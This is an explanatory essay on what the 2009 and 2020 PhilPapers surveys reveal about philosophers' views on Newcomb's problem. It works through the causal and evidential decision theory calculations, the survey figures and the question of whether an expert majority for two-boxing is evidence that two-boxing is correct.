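# The 2009 PhilPapers Survey on Newcomb's problem as evidence for causal decision theory

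## Newcomb's problem and what the surveys found

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. By the time the agent chooses, nothing can change what the boxes contain.

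Philosophers care about the problem largely because the two leading theories of rational choice seem to disagree about it. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, gives the standard pairing of causal decision theory (CDT) with two-boxing and evidential decision theory (EDT) with one-boxing. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, David Bourget and David Chalmers (2013) reported that 31% of the professional philosophers in their 2009 survey chose two boxes, 21% chose one, and 47% gave some other answer. People sometimes cite this result as expert support for CDT. Whether it provides that support depends first on what Bourget and Chalmers asked and which group each percentage describes.

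### The two calculations

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers in 1969. According to Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, it was this puzzle that led philosophers to develop CDT as something distinct from EDT. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a being that had never, so far as the agent knew, made a wrong prediction about the agent's choices. It is easier to calculate with a number, and *The philosopher's paradox*, a later paper on the problem, has a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The payoffs are these:

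| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. To value an act, the agent averages its possible payoffs, weighting each by the probability of getting it *given that* the agent performs that act. With a 99% predictor, learning that one is about to one-box makes it 99% likely that the million is there. Learning that one is about to two-box makes it 99% likely that it isn't. So:

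- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher. The predictor could be much less accurate than this and EDT would still favour one-boxing. With these payoffs, it only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

CDT is the view that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best. The choice has no effect on what the predictor did yesterday, so the agent should use the same probability for the million whichever act is under consideration. Call that probability *p*:

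- One box: *p* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever the value of *p*, so it makes no difference how confident the agent is that the million is there. The predictor's 99% record could affect only *p*, so it makes no difference either. Spencer calls this causal dominance, meaning that two-boxing is better on every hypothesis about the part of the world that the agent cannot influence.

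Nobody disputes either sum, but philosophers disagree about which probabilities should go into it, and especially about whether an agent should count the choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box when the choice cannot change it. Nozick presented the problem in roughly this way. In 1969 most philosophers knew the evidential rule from the work of Richard Jeffrey, and *Preface to this edition* (2016), from Cambridge University Press, describes Nozick's puzzle as a conflict between Jeffrey's rule and the principle of dominance, on which an agent should prefer an act that does better however the world turns out.

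Nozick also gave the first report of how people answer. He tried the problem on friends and students and found that nearly everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that they "divide almost evenly" over what it was, with each half thinking the other half silly. This was an impression from conversations, without counts, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring later change. It does show that thoughtful people were already evenly split when the problem was first published. Newcomb himself was a one-boxer, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).

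### The 2009 survey

Bourget and Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers Survey online from November 8 to December 1, 2009. They had no list of all the world's philosophers, so they surveyed the regular faculty of 99 leading departments. Of these, 89 were PhD-granting departments in English-speaking countries that scored 1.9 or more in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programmes. Bourget and Chalmers added ten others, seven of them in continental Europe, which they judged comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking departments. The United States had 62 of the 99 departments and the United Kingdom 18. The target faculty numbered 1,972, of whom 931 (47.2%) completed the survey.

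The surveyors acknowledge that this selection is strongly biased toward analytic and English-language philosophy, and say the results are a much better guide to what philosophers in such departments believe than to what philosophers of other traditions believe. They also looked for bias in who replied. Men responded more often than women (48% against 37.7%), and philosophers in Australasia more often than those in Canada. Correcting for differences of this kind changed every main answer by less than one percentage point. This leaves open whether people with a settled opinion about Newcomb's problem were more likely to respond.

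Newcomb's problem was one of thirty questions, and the only one from decision theory. The full question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Respondents got no description of the boxes, no sums of money and no figure for the predictor's accuracy, so they had to know the problem already to understand the question. It also didn't specify whether they should give the rational choice or the choice they would make themselves. The trolley problem question, by contrast, included a brief description of the case in brackets and the words "what ought one do?".

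Bourget and Chalmers kept the survey questions brief because spelling out the views would have required many more arbitrary choices and introduced new ambiguities. They also expected people to report the results under short labels anyway, and thought that using the same labels in the questions would be least misleading. As a result, each respondent answered the Newcomb question for whatever version of the case came to mind.

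A respondent could "accept" or "lean toward" either option, skip the question, or choose from a menu of other replies such as "agnostic/undecided" and "there is no fact of the matter". The software shuffled the order of the questions and of the options for each person. These were the results:

| Answer | Share of the 931 | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 31.4% | accept 20.5%, lean toward 10.8% |
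| One box | 21.3% | accept 11.7%, lean toward 9.6% |
| Other | 47.4% | insufficiently familiar 23.5%, undecided 13.3%, skipped 4.7%, question too unclear 2.0%, remaining options 3.9% |

In people, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, that is 292 for two boxes, 198 for one and 441 for everything else.

Writers who cite the survey describe these figures in ways that sound quite different. "31% of philosophers two-box" is correct for all 931 respondents. "60% of philosophers two-box" is correct only for the 490 who picked one of the two named options, since 292 of 490 is 59.6%. Spencer reports the result as about 60 to 40 among those who took a stand. Two-boxing is also described as the plurality view. More respondents chose two boxes than one, but the "other" answers together outnumbered each of those options. "Insufficiently familiar" alone (23.5%) was more common than outright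 acceptance of two boxes (20.5%).

Nearly nine in ten of the 441 respondents outside the named options were unfamiliar with the problem, were undecided, or skipped the question (41.5 of 47.4 percentage points). That leaves about 6% of all respondents who could have held that the question was too unclear, that it has no true answer, that both options are acceptable, or something similar. Because so many respondents took no position, it would be wrong to say that two thirds of philosophers reject two-boxing. Only the question about theories of time left a larger share of respondents outside the named options (58.2%).

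Unfamiliarity with Newcomb's problem was unusually common for the survey. Only 2.5% of respondents called themselves insufficiently familiar with the dispute over moral realism, and 14.8% with the one over moral motivation. Excluding respondents who were unfamiliar with Newcomb's problem or skipped the question, but keeping the undecided, about 44% favored two boxes and 30% favored one. This is arguably the fairest single summary of informed opinion in the 99 departments, because people who know the problem and remain undecided have a view worth counting.

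Among the 490 respondents who chose, 292 favored two boxes and 198 favored one. That lead is too large to be noise, since it is more than four standard deviations from the even split expected if each person had tossed a coin. Two-boxers were also somewhat firmer, with about 65% accepting their answer outright, compared with about 55% of one-boxers.

In a companion exercise, 216 of the target faculty guessed the survey's results. Excluding "other" answers, their average guess for two-boxing was 60.0%, and the actual figure was 59.6%. This accuracy was partly luck, since individual guesses missed by 15.7 points on average but the errors cancelled out. On many other questions the errors did not cancel out, and the average guess was off by 15 points or more.

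Philosophers' answers on Newcomb's problem were not closely tied to the larger divisions in the field. Bourget and Chalmers ran a principal component analysis, which summarizes many answers using a few underlying dimensions. Five dimensions were fairly easy to label, including anti-naturalism and rationalism, and two-boxing was not prominent in any of them. It appeared in a seventh, along with classical logic and the view that the standards for "knowing" something do not shift with context. Bourget and Chalmers could not say what that dimension captured, and it changed with the method of analysis.

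### The specialists in 2009

Respondents could list up to six areas of specialisation, and 31 of the 931 listed decision theory. Of these specialists, 19 chose two boxes, 8 chose one box and 4 gave other answers. When Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists with non-specialists, they excluded the "other" answers because non-specialists are much more likely to be unfamiliar with a problem. Among the remaining answers, 70% of specialists and 59% of non-specialists chose two boxes.

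The sample is too small to establish that opinion moves toward two boxes as knowledge increases, though people who cite the survey in favour of CDT tend to like this comparison because it seems to show that. The 70% is 19 specialists out of 27, and if three of those 19 had answered the other way, specialists and non-specialists would have been level. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a *z* of about 1.2, meaning that the gap is 1.2 times its standard error. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in four. The 2009 data are therefore compatible both with specialists favouring two boxes more than their colleagues do and with the two groups having the same views.

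### The 2020 survey

The surveyors polled philosophers again from October 15 to November 16, 2020, and this appears to be the latest large poll of professional philosophers on Newcomb's problem. They kept the wording of the Newcomb question but targeted a much broader group. It consisted of regular faculty in six English-speaking countries, at philosophy departments with a bachelor's programme and at least four members, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of the 7,685 people in this group, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

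PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the headline result as 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one. The differences from the 2009 figures of 31.4% and 21.3% do not mean that support for both answers grew, or that one-boxing grew faster, and PhilPeople warns readers against making the comparison.

Most of the apparent growth comes from a change in who was counted. In 2009 the surveyors included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem, and classed them as "other". In 2020 they left such people out of the main results. That excluded 714 people, 40% of all respondents, so the published percentages describe the remaining 1,071. Including these 714 people would lower the share of two-boxers, of whom there were 418, from 39.0% to 23.4%, which would look like a steep fall since 2009. Neither the rise nor the fall is evidence about whether philosophers changed their minds.

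The 2020 survey also covered a wider group, in which far more philosophers did not know the problem. Those who chose an option were more evenly divided, with about 56% choosing two boxes. The 2020 format also made it easier to endorse several answers, but counting only people who endorsed two boxes and nothing else lowers the two-box share only slightly, from 39.0% to 38.5%.

To compare the results properly with those of 2009, the surveyors selected 100 departments by similar criteria. Of the 2,407 philosophers in those departments, 648 had responded. The surveyors again counted skipped questions and "unfamiliar" answers as "other". They also separately examined the responses of 2009 target faculty members who answered both surveys.

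| Group | Year | Two boxes | One box | Other | Two boxes among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 target faculty | 2009 | 31.4% | 21.3% | 47.4% | 60% |
| Comparable departments | 2020 | 31.2% | 20.1% | 48.7% | 61% |
| Same people | 2009 | 35.0% | 23.1% | 41.9% | 60% |
| Same people | 2020 | 33.5% | 21.7% | 44.8% | 61% |

Support for two-boxing and one-boxing barely changed between 2009 and 2020. In comparable departments, two-boxing went from 31.4% to 31.2% and one-boxing from 21.3% to 20.1%. The changes are also small when the 2009 figures are converted to the 2020 base, which counts only those familiar with the problem. On that base, roughly 44% favored two-boxing and 30% one-boxing in 2009, compared with 43% and 28% in comparable departments in 2020.

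Philosophers who answered both times had been more likely than their colleagues to hold an opinion initially. Among them, one-boxing and two-boxing each lost about 1.5 percentage points to "other", and the balance between the two did not change. These are net figures, so some individuals may have switched in each direction and cancelled each other out. But if further reflection were steadily drawing philosophers to one answer, the balance should have shifted at least slightly over the decade.

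It is reasonable to conclude from the 2020 survey, as it was not from the 2009 one, that decision theorists favour two boxes more heavily than other philosophers do. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online commentary by a critic of two-boxing, gives separate figures for 48 decision theorists who were familiar with the problem, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one. Among respondents who picked a named option, 22.7% of specialists and 46.1% of everyone else chose one box. This 23-point gap is twice the 2009 gap and was statistically significant at the 5% level by the surveyors' test. Some of the 48 may well have been among the 31 specialists of 2009, so the second result is not a fully independent check on the first.

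The same commentary suggests that decision theorists favour two-boxing more than they used to. It cites the comparable departments, where 73% of decision theorists chose two boxes in 2020 and 23% chose one. That group had only 22 members, compared with 31 in 2009, so a few people joining or leaving the sample would be enough to produce the difference.

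## Whether an answer of "two boxes" is a vote for causal decision theory

The 2009 survey asked philosophers about one case, Newcomb's problem, but not which theory of rational choice they accept. Writers still treat the answers as a count of each theory's supporters. For example, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues cite the survey in *The Evidentialist's Wager* to support the claim that CDT has more adherents than EDT. This use of the survey assumes that people who take two boxes do so because they hold CDT, and that people who hold CDT take two boxes. Philosophers have published exceptions to both assumptions. CDT is a claim about every decision, so a philosopher can agree with its verdict on Newcomb's problem and still reject it because of its verdict on another case.

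### Two-boxing without CDT

According to Ellery Eells's tickle defence (1982), even EDT can recommend two boxes. Spohn (2012) reconstructs the argument in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*. The forecast and the choice agree too often for coincidence, and neither causes the other, so some earlier factor must cause both. That factor can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent can know. Once the agent has taken these into account, the choice gives no further evidence about the earlier factor, and so none about the forecast. The million is then equally probable given either choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends two boxes.

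The tickle defense gets its name from a related case, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge (the tickle), those who have already noticed the urge learn nothing more about their health by smoking.

Eells's defence requires an agent with good self-knowledge. It also fails if the choice is still strong evidence about the forecast after the agent has taken those beliefs and desires into account, as the usual calculation for EDT assumes. But the survey question didn't specify either condition, so a respondent who accepted Eells's argument could have answered "two boxes" while supporting EDT.

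A philosopher can also take two boxes and reject both theories. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) says that cases like the smoking lesion converted him to CDT, but that he then found cases it gets wrong. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths but would much rather live in a world with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

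In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2011), Wedgwood assigns values to the outcomes in a version of this case. Pressing is worth +10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if the agent is one, while not pressing is worth 0. CDT uses the agent's present probability *p* of being a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 10 − 100*p*. CDT thus recommends pressing whenever *p* is below 10%, although anyone who decided to press would then have to expect to die. Egan found that nearly everyone considers pressing irrational, and called such problems "fatal" for CDT, but had no replacement for it.

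Wedgwood does offer one, now known as benchmark theory. It scores each option against a benchmark for each possible state of the world. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, a critical discussion, describes the benchmark as the average value of the available options in that state. The theory weights these scores by the probability of each state given the act, as EDT does. In Newcomb's problem the options differ by $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so one-boxing scores −500 and two-boxing +500 in both states. The theory therefore recommends two-boxing however good the predictor is. In the button case, pressing scores −45 given that the agent presses, and not pressing scores −5 given that the agent doesn't, so the theory recommends not pressing. Wedgwood is therefore a two-boxer who thinks CDT and EDT are both false.

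Arif Ahmed challenges this combination in *Smokers and psychos*, arguing that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about Egan's cases. His argument matters for deciding which theory is true, but not for interpreting the survey, which recorded people's beliefs whether or not they were consistent.

In *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), Spencer and Wells endorse taking both boxes but reject the usual argument for it, that a rational agent never chooses a causally dominated option. In their counterexample, the agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected the agent not to choose, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. For either button,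 using the right hand is $5 better whatever the boxes contain. But agents who use the right hand average $15 and those who use the left average $50, so Spencer and Wells conclude that the rational agent uses the left hand. CDT's rule always favours the right hand, so they reject that rule too.

Their own argument for two-boxing is that an agent must take an option if the agent can know that it would in fact pay most, and would still know this after deciding to take it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The button case doesn't, because deciding to press one button with the right hand gives the agent a reason to think the other button would have paid more.

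How much these views weaken the inference from the survey depends on how broadly one uses the label "CDT". Spencer and Wells keep CDT's rule for cases where the agent has the right kind of stable knowledge. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* revises the orthodox theory but stays within the causal tradition. A two-box answer from any of these writers would support the idea that causation matters to rational choice, but not the rule that one should always choose the act with the best expected effects. Eells's argument and Egan's cases were available by 2009, but the theories of Wedgwood and of Spencer and Wells appeared later, so these later theories show which positions are possible, not which ones respondents held.

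### One-boxing with CDT

Spohn was, by his own account, an "ardent" two-boxer from 1976 and later came to think that causal decision theorists should take one box. His argument separates an act from the decision that produces it. He introduces it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the toxin causes a few hours of sickness. Drinking at noon can't affect the reward, so it looks pointless. But a firm decision made before midnight causes both the reward and the drinking, and the $10,000 outweighs the sickness. An agent who compares the effects of possible *decisions* will therefore decide to drink, and then drink.

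Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the agent decided before the forecast and the predictor detected the decision, the decision is a cause of the million being there. Deciding to one-box then has much better effects than deciding to two-box, so CDT, applied to decisions, favours one box without any backwards causation.

The agent in the story seems to start deliberating only in front of the boxes, after the forecast, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. Spohn replies that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and merely discovers this by deliberating, much as people have settled beliefs about questions they've never considered. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account. A two-boxer will say that the account changes the subject, because the agent in front of the boxes has to choose an act now, and taking both is still the better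 act.

In the essay collection that Spencer reviewed, Huw Price and Yang Liu offer another way to combine one-boxing with CDT. They argue that if causation depends partly on the agent's perspective, then one-boxing counts as causing the million to be in the box, and CDT recommends it.

### Hedging between theories

A philosopher who thinks CDT is probably true may still prefer to take one box, because what one would do when unsure which theory is right can differ from what the best theory recommends. Carl Shulman made this point about the PhilPapers results in *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* (2013). Someone who gives one-boxing theories a 1 in 10 chance of being right might one-box when the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one, but not when it may hold only twice as much.

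The effect can be large with the 99% predictor. Suppose the agent has credence *q* in EDT and 1 − *q* in CDT, and a dollar of advantage counts the same under either theory. One-boxing is then the better bet when *q* × (EDT's advantage for one box) exceeds (1 − *q*) × (CDT's advantage for two).

| Possible prize in the opaque box | One-boxing's lead under EDT | Two-boxing's lead under CDT | One-boxing pays if credence in EDT exceeds |
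|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | about 0.1% |
| $2,000 | $960 | $1,000 | about 51% |

With the standard sums, then, someone 99% confident in CDT should take one box if they hedge in this way. Hedging at these stakes would never move a supporter of EDT to two boxes, so it can only shift answers toward one box. Some of the 198 one-box answers may have come from people who thought CDT more likely to be true. If so, the lead for two boxes understates support for CDT.

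It's unclear how many respondents hedged, but those who only leaned toward two boxes were probably reporting which choice they thought correct. They made up about a tenth of all respondents and included 6 of the 31 specialists. Since they only leaned, they presumably gave EDT more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so they would have one-boxed if they had been hedging in dollars.

*Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) develops hedging into a general approach. The agent scores each option under every decision theory, weights the scores by credence in the theories, and picks the option with the highest total. The usual evidence that people reason this way is that their judgments change with the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which the opaque box may hold a million doses of a life-saving cure and the transparent box holds a stick of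 gum. One-boxing seems right, since according to CDT taking both boxes gains only the gum. In a second case, the transparent box holds a million doses and the opaque box holds either nothing or a million doses plus the gum, and two-boxing seems right. They also report an experiment in which people one-boxed more often when more was at stake for EDT.

The second case is weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill's earlier summary of the idea, suggested that doubts about the predictor would explain the judgment just as well, and the arithmetic supports this. If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing saves 990,000 lives on average by EDT's calculation and two-boxing saves 1,010,000, so EDT also recommends two boxes and there is no conflict with CDT to hedge against.

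Another objection is that the two theories' stakes may not be comparable. EDT's $979,000 is how much better the news would be if the agent took one box, while CDT's $1,000 is how much more the agent would gain by taking both. A committed causalist may deny that the first figure measures anything at stake. MacAskill and colleagues reply that CDT and EDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. Both take as given how much the agent values each outcome, so dollars or lives can serve as a common scale.

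This reply seems reasonable for outcomes, though it doesn't require anyone to trade the two kinds of expected value one for one. Some cases need no trade at all. If the transparent box is empty, both options have the same expected value under CDT, while taking one box is worth $980,000 more under EDT, so a person 90% confident in CDT loses nothing by its standards in taking one box. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a further problem, that an agent may also be uncertain how to hedge, then how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. For the survey, though, it matters only whether respondents hedged, rightly or wrongly.

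### Different readings of the question

Some details the survey left open can change a respondent's answer without changing their theory. *The philosopher's paradox* argues for one box when the predictor's success reflects a real causal process, but accepts two boxes when the success is just a run of lucky guesses. The paper also reports a suggestion by Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit that people's intuitions may partly reflect doubt that such a reliable predictor could exist.

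A careful supporter of EDT would take two boxes only if they doubted the predictor almost completely. If the predictor is either 99% accurate or merely guessing, EDT favours one box as long as the probability that it is 99% accurate is above about 0.1%. People who rely on intuition may reason less carefully. Respondents could also have imagined that their choice affects the earlier prediction, in which case CDT would recommend one box. This possibility seems to influence people without philosophical training. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a majority for one box in its first study and a majority for two in its second, which did more to exclude backwards causation.

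Specialists are much less likely to have been confused in these ways, since they know the standard set-up, including that the choice has no effect on the boxes. Few respondents, specialist or not, called the question too unclear. Misreadings may explain some non-specialists' answers, but they are a poor explanation of the 19 to 8 split among decision theorists.

### The reasons specialists give

A defender of the usual reading can accept all these exceptions and still hold that CDT is the most common reason specialists give for taking two boxes. The survey didn't collect reasons, so the evidence for this comes from descriptions by people who know the literature. Spencer and Wells reject the argument from causal dominance but call it the standard argument for two-boxing, citing James Joyce, David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and Jordan Howard Sobel, and they label the positions of Eells and Spohn heterodox.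 Spohn, while arguing for one-boxing, wrote that the impression that some version of CDT is right was "overwhelming", and that it supported the intuition in favour of two-boxing. *The philosopher's paradox*, which also defends one-boxing, describes the causal analysis by Allan Gibbard and William Harper as the canon. These writers all disagree with some part of the usual view, so they had little reason to exaggerate its popularity.

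Their testimony makes it likely that most two-boxing specialists held CDT or something close to it. But only 19 of the 292 two-box answers came from specialists. The other 273 respondents work mainly on other subjects, and many may have reasoned only that the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the predictor did. CDT implies that this reasoning is sound, but a person can accept it without holding CDT or any other general theory of how to choose.

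## Whether the philosophers' majority is evidence of the right answer

Writers use the survey result to support three claims: that philosophers are divided over Newcomb's problem, that CDT is popular, and that taking two boxes is correct. The figures alone show the division. They show that CDT is popular only if two-boxers generally hold the theory. They are evidence that two-boxing is correct only if philosophers are more likely to be right than wrong about this kind of question, which the survey didn't test.

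### What writers use the result for

Academic authors mostly cite the surveys to show that opinion is divided. Spencer cites Bourget and Chalmers for a more rigorous survey that found a divide similar to the one Nozick reported. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* uses the 2020 figures as a comparison for people without philosophical training. Neither work offers the lead for two boxes as a reason to take two boxes. Neal (2026) begins *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* by noting that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. Neal then defends CDT, but does so by describing in detail how a predictor could really work.

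MacAskill and colleagues cite the survey to show that CDT has more adherents than EDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting money from causal decision theorists*, call CDT "probably the most popular variant" of expected utility maximisation and then argue against it, so they evidently don't take its popularity as a sign that it is true.

People argue mainly in online debates that two-boxing is probably correct because philosophers favour it. The clearest example is a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality where one-boxers are a large majority.

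### Shulman's argument from expert opinion

Shulman (2013), in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, compared three groups from the 2009 survey. Philosophy undergraduates, who could take an open version of the survey, split about evenly, with 40 for one box and 35 for two. Faculty, who have learned more, favoured two boxes by 292 to 198, and decision theorists by 19 to 8. Shulman favours one box but took this pattern as a reason to re-examine that view, since several rules of thumb about expert opinion favoured two boxes.

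Older polls of the general public seem to extend the pattern. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews three of them. In 1974, about 74% of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in after an article on the problem chose one box, as did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment and 65% of the 40 participants in a 1992 experiment. Two-boxing was less common in all three than among Shulman's undergraduates.

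The pattern doesn't hold in every poll. A majority of laypeople chose two boxes in the paper's second study, which did more to rule out backwards causation. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how well people understand the set-up. That would still give two-boxing some support, because if people choose two boxes more often once they understand that their choice can't affect the prediction, some one-box answers come from a mistake about the case.

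The undergraduate figures are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 217 undergraduates, 114 said they were insufficiently familiar with the problem, and only 75 chose one-boxing or two-boxing. With so few answers, the true two-box share among similar students could be anywhere from about 35% to 58%. The gap between undergraduates and faculty is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard (*z* is about 2.1), but the test assumes random samples, and these undergraduates were volunteers.

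The comparison is also between different people, and nobody followed the undergraduates to see whether they changed their minds. Shulman acknowledges that faculty have been further selected as well as having studied more. Among the philosophers who answered both surveys, the split between one-boxing and two-boxing hardly changed in eleven years. If learning more does push people toward two-boxing, it seems to do so before they become faculty.

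Shulman also points out that two-boxers are more likely to hold other majority views among philosophers, such as atheism and physicalism (the view that the mind is physical). This adds little, because the correlation between two-boxing and atheism was 0.125, and Bourget and Chalmers caution that many researchers consider correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 too weak to reveal any underlying mechanism.

### How much the votes should count

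To test the argument with numbers, suppose each voter has a 55% chance of choosing the right answer, whichever it is, and that voters err independently. A vote for two boxes is then 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely if two-boxing is right as if one-boxing is right. A vote for one box is equally strong evidence for one-boxing, so opposing votes cancel and only the size of the lead matters. A lead of *d* votes favours the leading answer by (0.55/0.45)^*d* to 1.

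| Voters | Votes for two boxes and for one | Lead | Odds favouring two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, all independent | 19 and 8 | 11 | about 9 to 1 |
| Faculty, all independent | 292 and 198 | 94 | about 156 million to 1 |
| Faculty, counted as ten independent voters | 6 and 4 | 2 | about 1.5 to 1 |

Someone who began with no opinion would be 90% confident that taking two boxes is right after learning the specialists' answers, and almost certain after learning the faculty's. It would be strange to be that certain because of respondents who were much less certain themselves. About a third of the faculty who chose two boxes only leaned toward that answer.

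Nearly all of that certainty comes from assuming that the philosophers vote independently. If shared training makes the whole faculty equivalent to only ten independent voters, who split 6 to 4, a person with no prior opinion should raise their confidence in the majority's answer from 50% to 60%.

Even a small correlation between voters' errors is enough to reduce 490 people to the equivalent of about ten independent voters. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula in survey statistics counts *n* voters as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.1, the 490 count as 9.8, and no number of extra voters could raise the total above 10. The 27 specialists would count as 7.5. Their votes would favour two-boxing by about 1.8 to 1, slightly more than the faculty's do, because two-boxing has a proportionally larger lead among them.

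Nobody has measured *r*, the correlation between voters' judgments, for philosophers, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on it. If *r* = 0.02, the faculty count as about 45 independent voters, and their votes are evidence for two-boxing at odds of nearly 6 to 1.

The survey contains some signs of dependence. About 70% of the respondents who reported where they earned their doctorate had earned it in the United States. The cluster of views that includes two-boxing was also weakly correlated (0.14) with identifying with David Lewis, one of the main defenders of CDT. A commenter on Shulman's post said that a university department with a leading proponent of a theory would unsurprisingly have many other supporters of it. Shulman guessed that new graduate students would shift somewhat toward one-boxing if they read computer science papers about programs that can inspect each other's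 code. If so, the specialists' vote depends partly on what decision theorists happen to read.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman argues that if one expert would agree with another whether or not the other was right, the agreement adds no evidence. But experts who learned an argument from the same source may each have checked it for flaws. Philosophers get a good deal of professional credit for finding flaws in famous arguments, so the agreement of 292 two-boxers is stronger evidence than a single opinion.

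### Whether philosophers do better than chance

The calculation also depends on the assumption that philosophers are right more often than not, which the vote can't confirm. Even if every voter were independent, a 60–40 split would fit equally well whether two-boxing is right and philosophers get this question right about 60% of the time, or one-boxing is right and they get it right about 40% of the time. Which is more likely depends on how plausible it was beforehand that philosophers would do better than chance. Someone who put that at 80%, and had no prior opinion about the boxes, should end up with odds of about 4 to 1 for two-boxing, and polling another thousand philosophers wouldn't raise those odds.

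Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that views popular among philosophers are more likely to be true. They describe the argument that philosophers, after years of reflection, might count as experts in the way that scientists do on evolution or climate change, but they point out that philosophy arguably converges less over time than science does. They took the same position when reporting the 2020 results, saying it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge to the truth.

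The worry about philosophers' failure to converge applies well to Newcomb's problem, since the two sides are about as far from agreement as they were in 2009. But this only puts an upper limit on how reliable philosophers can be. If each were right 60% of the time, a 60–40 split would persist and the majority would be correct.

The lack of feedback is a more serious difficulty. Goldman suggests that a layperson's best way to judge an expert may be to look at the expert's track record. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Decision theorists have no such record on Newcomb's problem, because the two sides disagree even about whether the agents who end up richer chose rationally.

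Philosophers' judgments can shift with the order of questions. In the 2020 survey, the share who would divert a runaway trolley to save five people at the cost of one differed by almost 12 percentage points depending on whether respondents had already seen a question about pushing a man off a bridge to save five. A judgment that shifts this easily is poor evidence of the right answer. The surveyors then checked every pair of questions for order effects, using a threshold at which they expected about one false positive. Only two effects passed it, and neither involved Newcomb's problem. Answers to Newcomb's problem therefore seem fairly stable when question order changes, though they could still be wrong.

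Philosophers also disagree about how much weight to give the views of others who have considered the same arguments. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) argues that people should move toward the views of equally well-placed people who disagree with them. Thomas Kelly's *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) argues that someone who has weighed the arguments correctly doesn't have to move, because other people's verdicts on those arguments aren't further evidence about the question. If Kelly is right, the survey is useful mainly to people who haven't worked through the arguments.

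On Christensen's view, the survey should affect people's confidence more, but not only in favor of two-boxing. A one-boxer should become less confident on learning that most philosophers with an opinion disagree, and so should a very confident two-boxer on learning that 40% of them favor one-boxing. Someone who adopted the faculty's balance of opinion would be about 60% confident in two-boxing. As Shulman notes, even a modest credence in one-boxing could justify taking one box at the standard stakes. A person could therefore defer to the experts about which answer is correct and still take only the opaque box.

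### Whether decision theorists are self-selected

Shulman's argument relies heavily on the specialists, who know the arguments best. The gap between decision theorists and other philosophers on Newcomb's problem was among the 2020 survey's largest gaps between specialists and non-specialists. The largest by far was in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists endorsed theism, compared with 17% of non-specialists. These specialists were also much more likely to think that a designer explains why the universe's physical constants suit life (74% against 13%). In 2009, among those who took a side, about 79% of specialists and 13% of non-specialists chose theism.

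Few atheist philosophers treat the theist majority among philosophers of religion as strong evidence that God exists. They can reply that many of these specialists chose the field because they already believed in God. If so, the majority reflects who enters the field and is weak evidence of what its arguments support.

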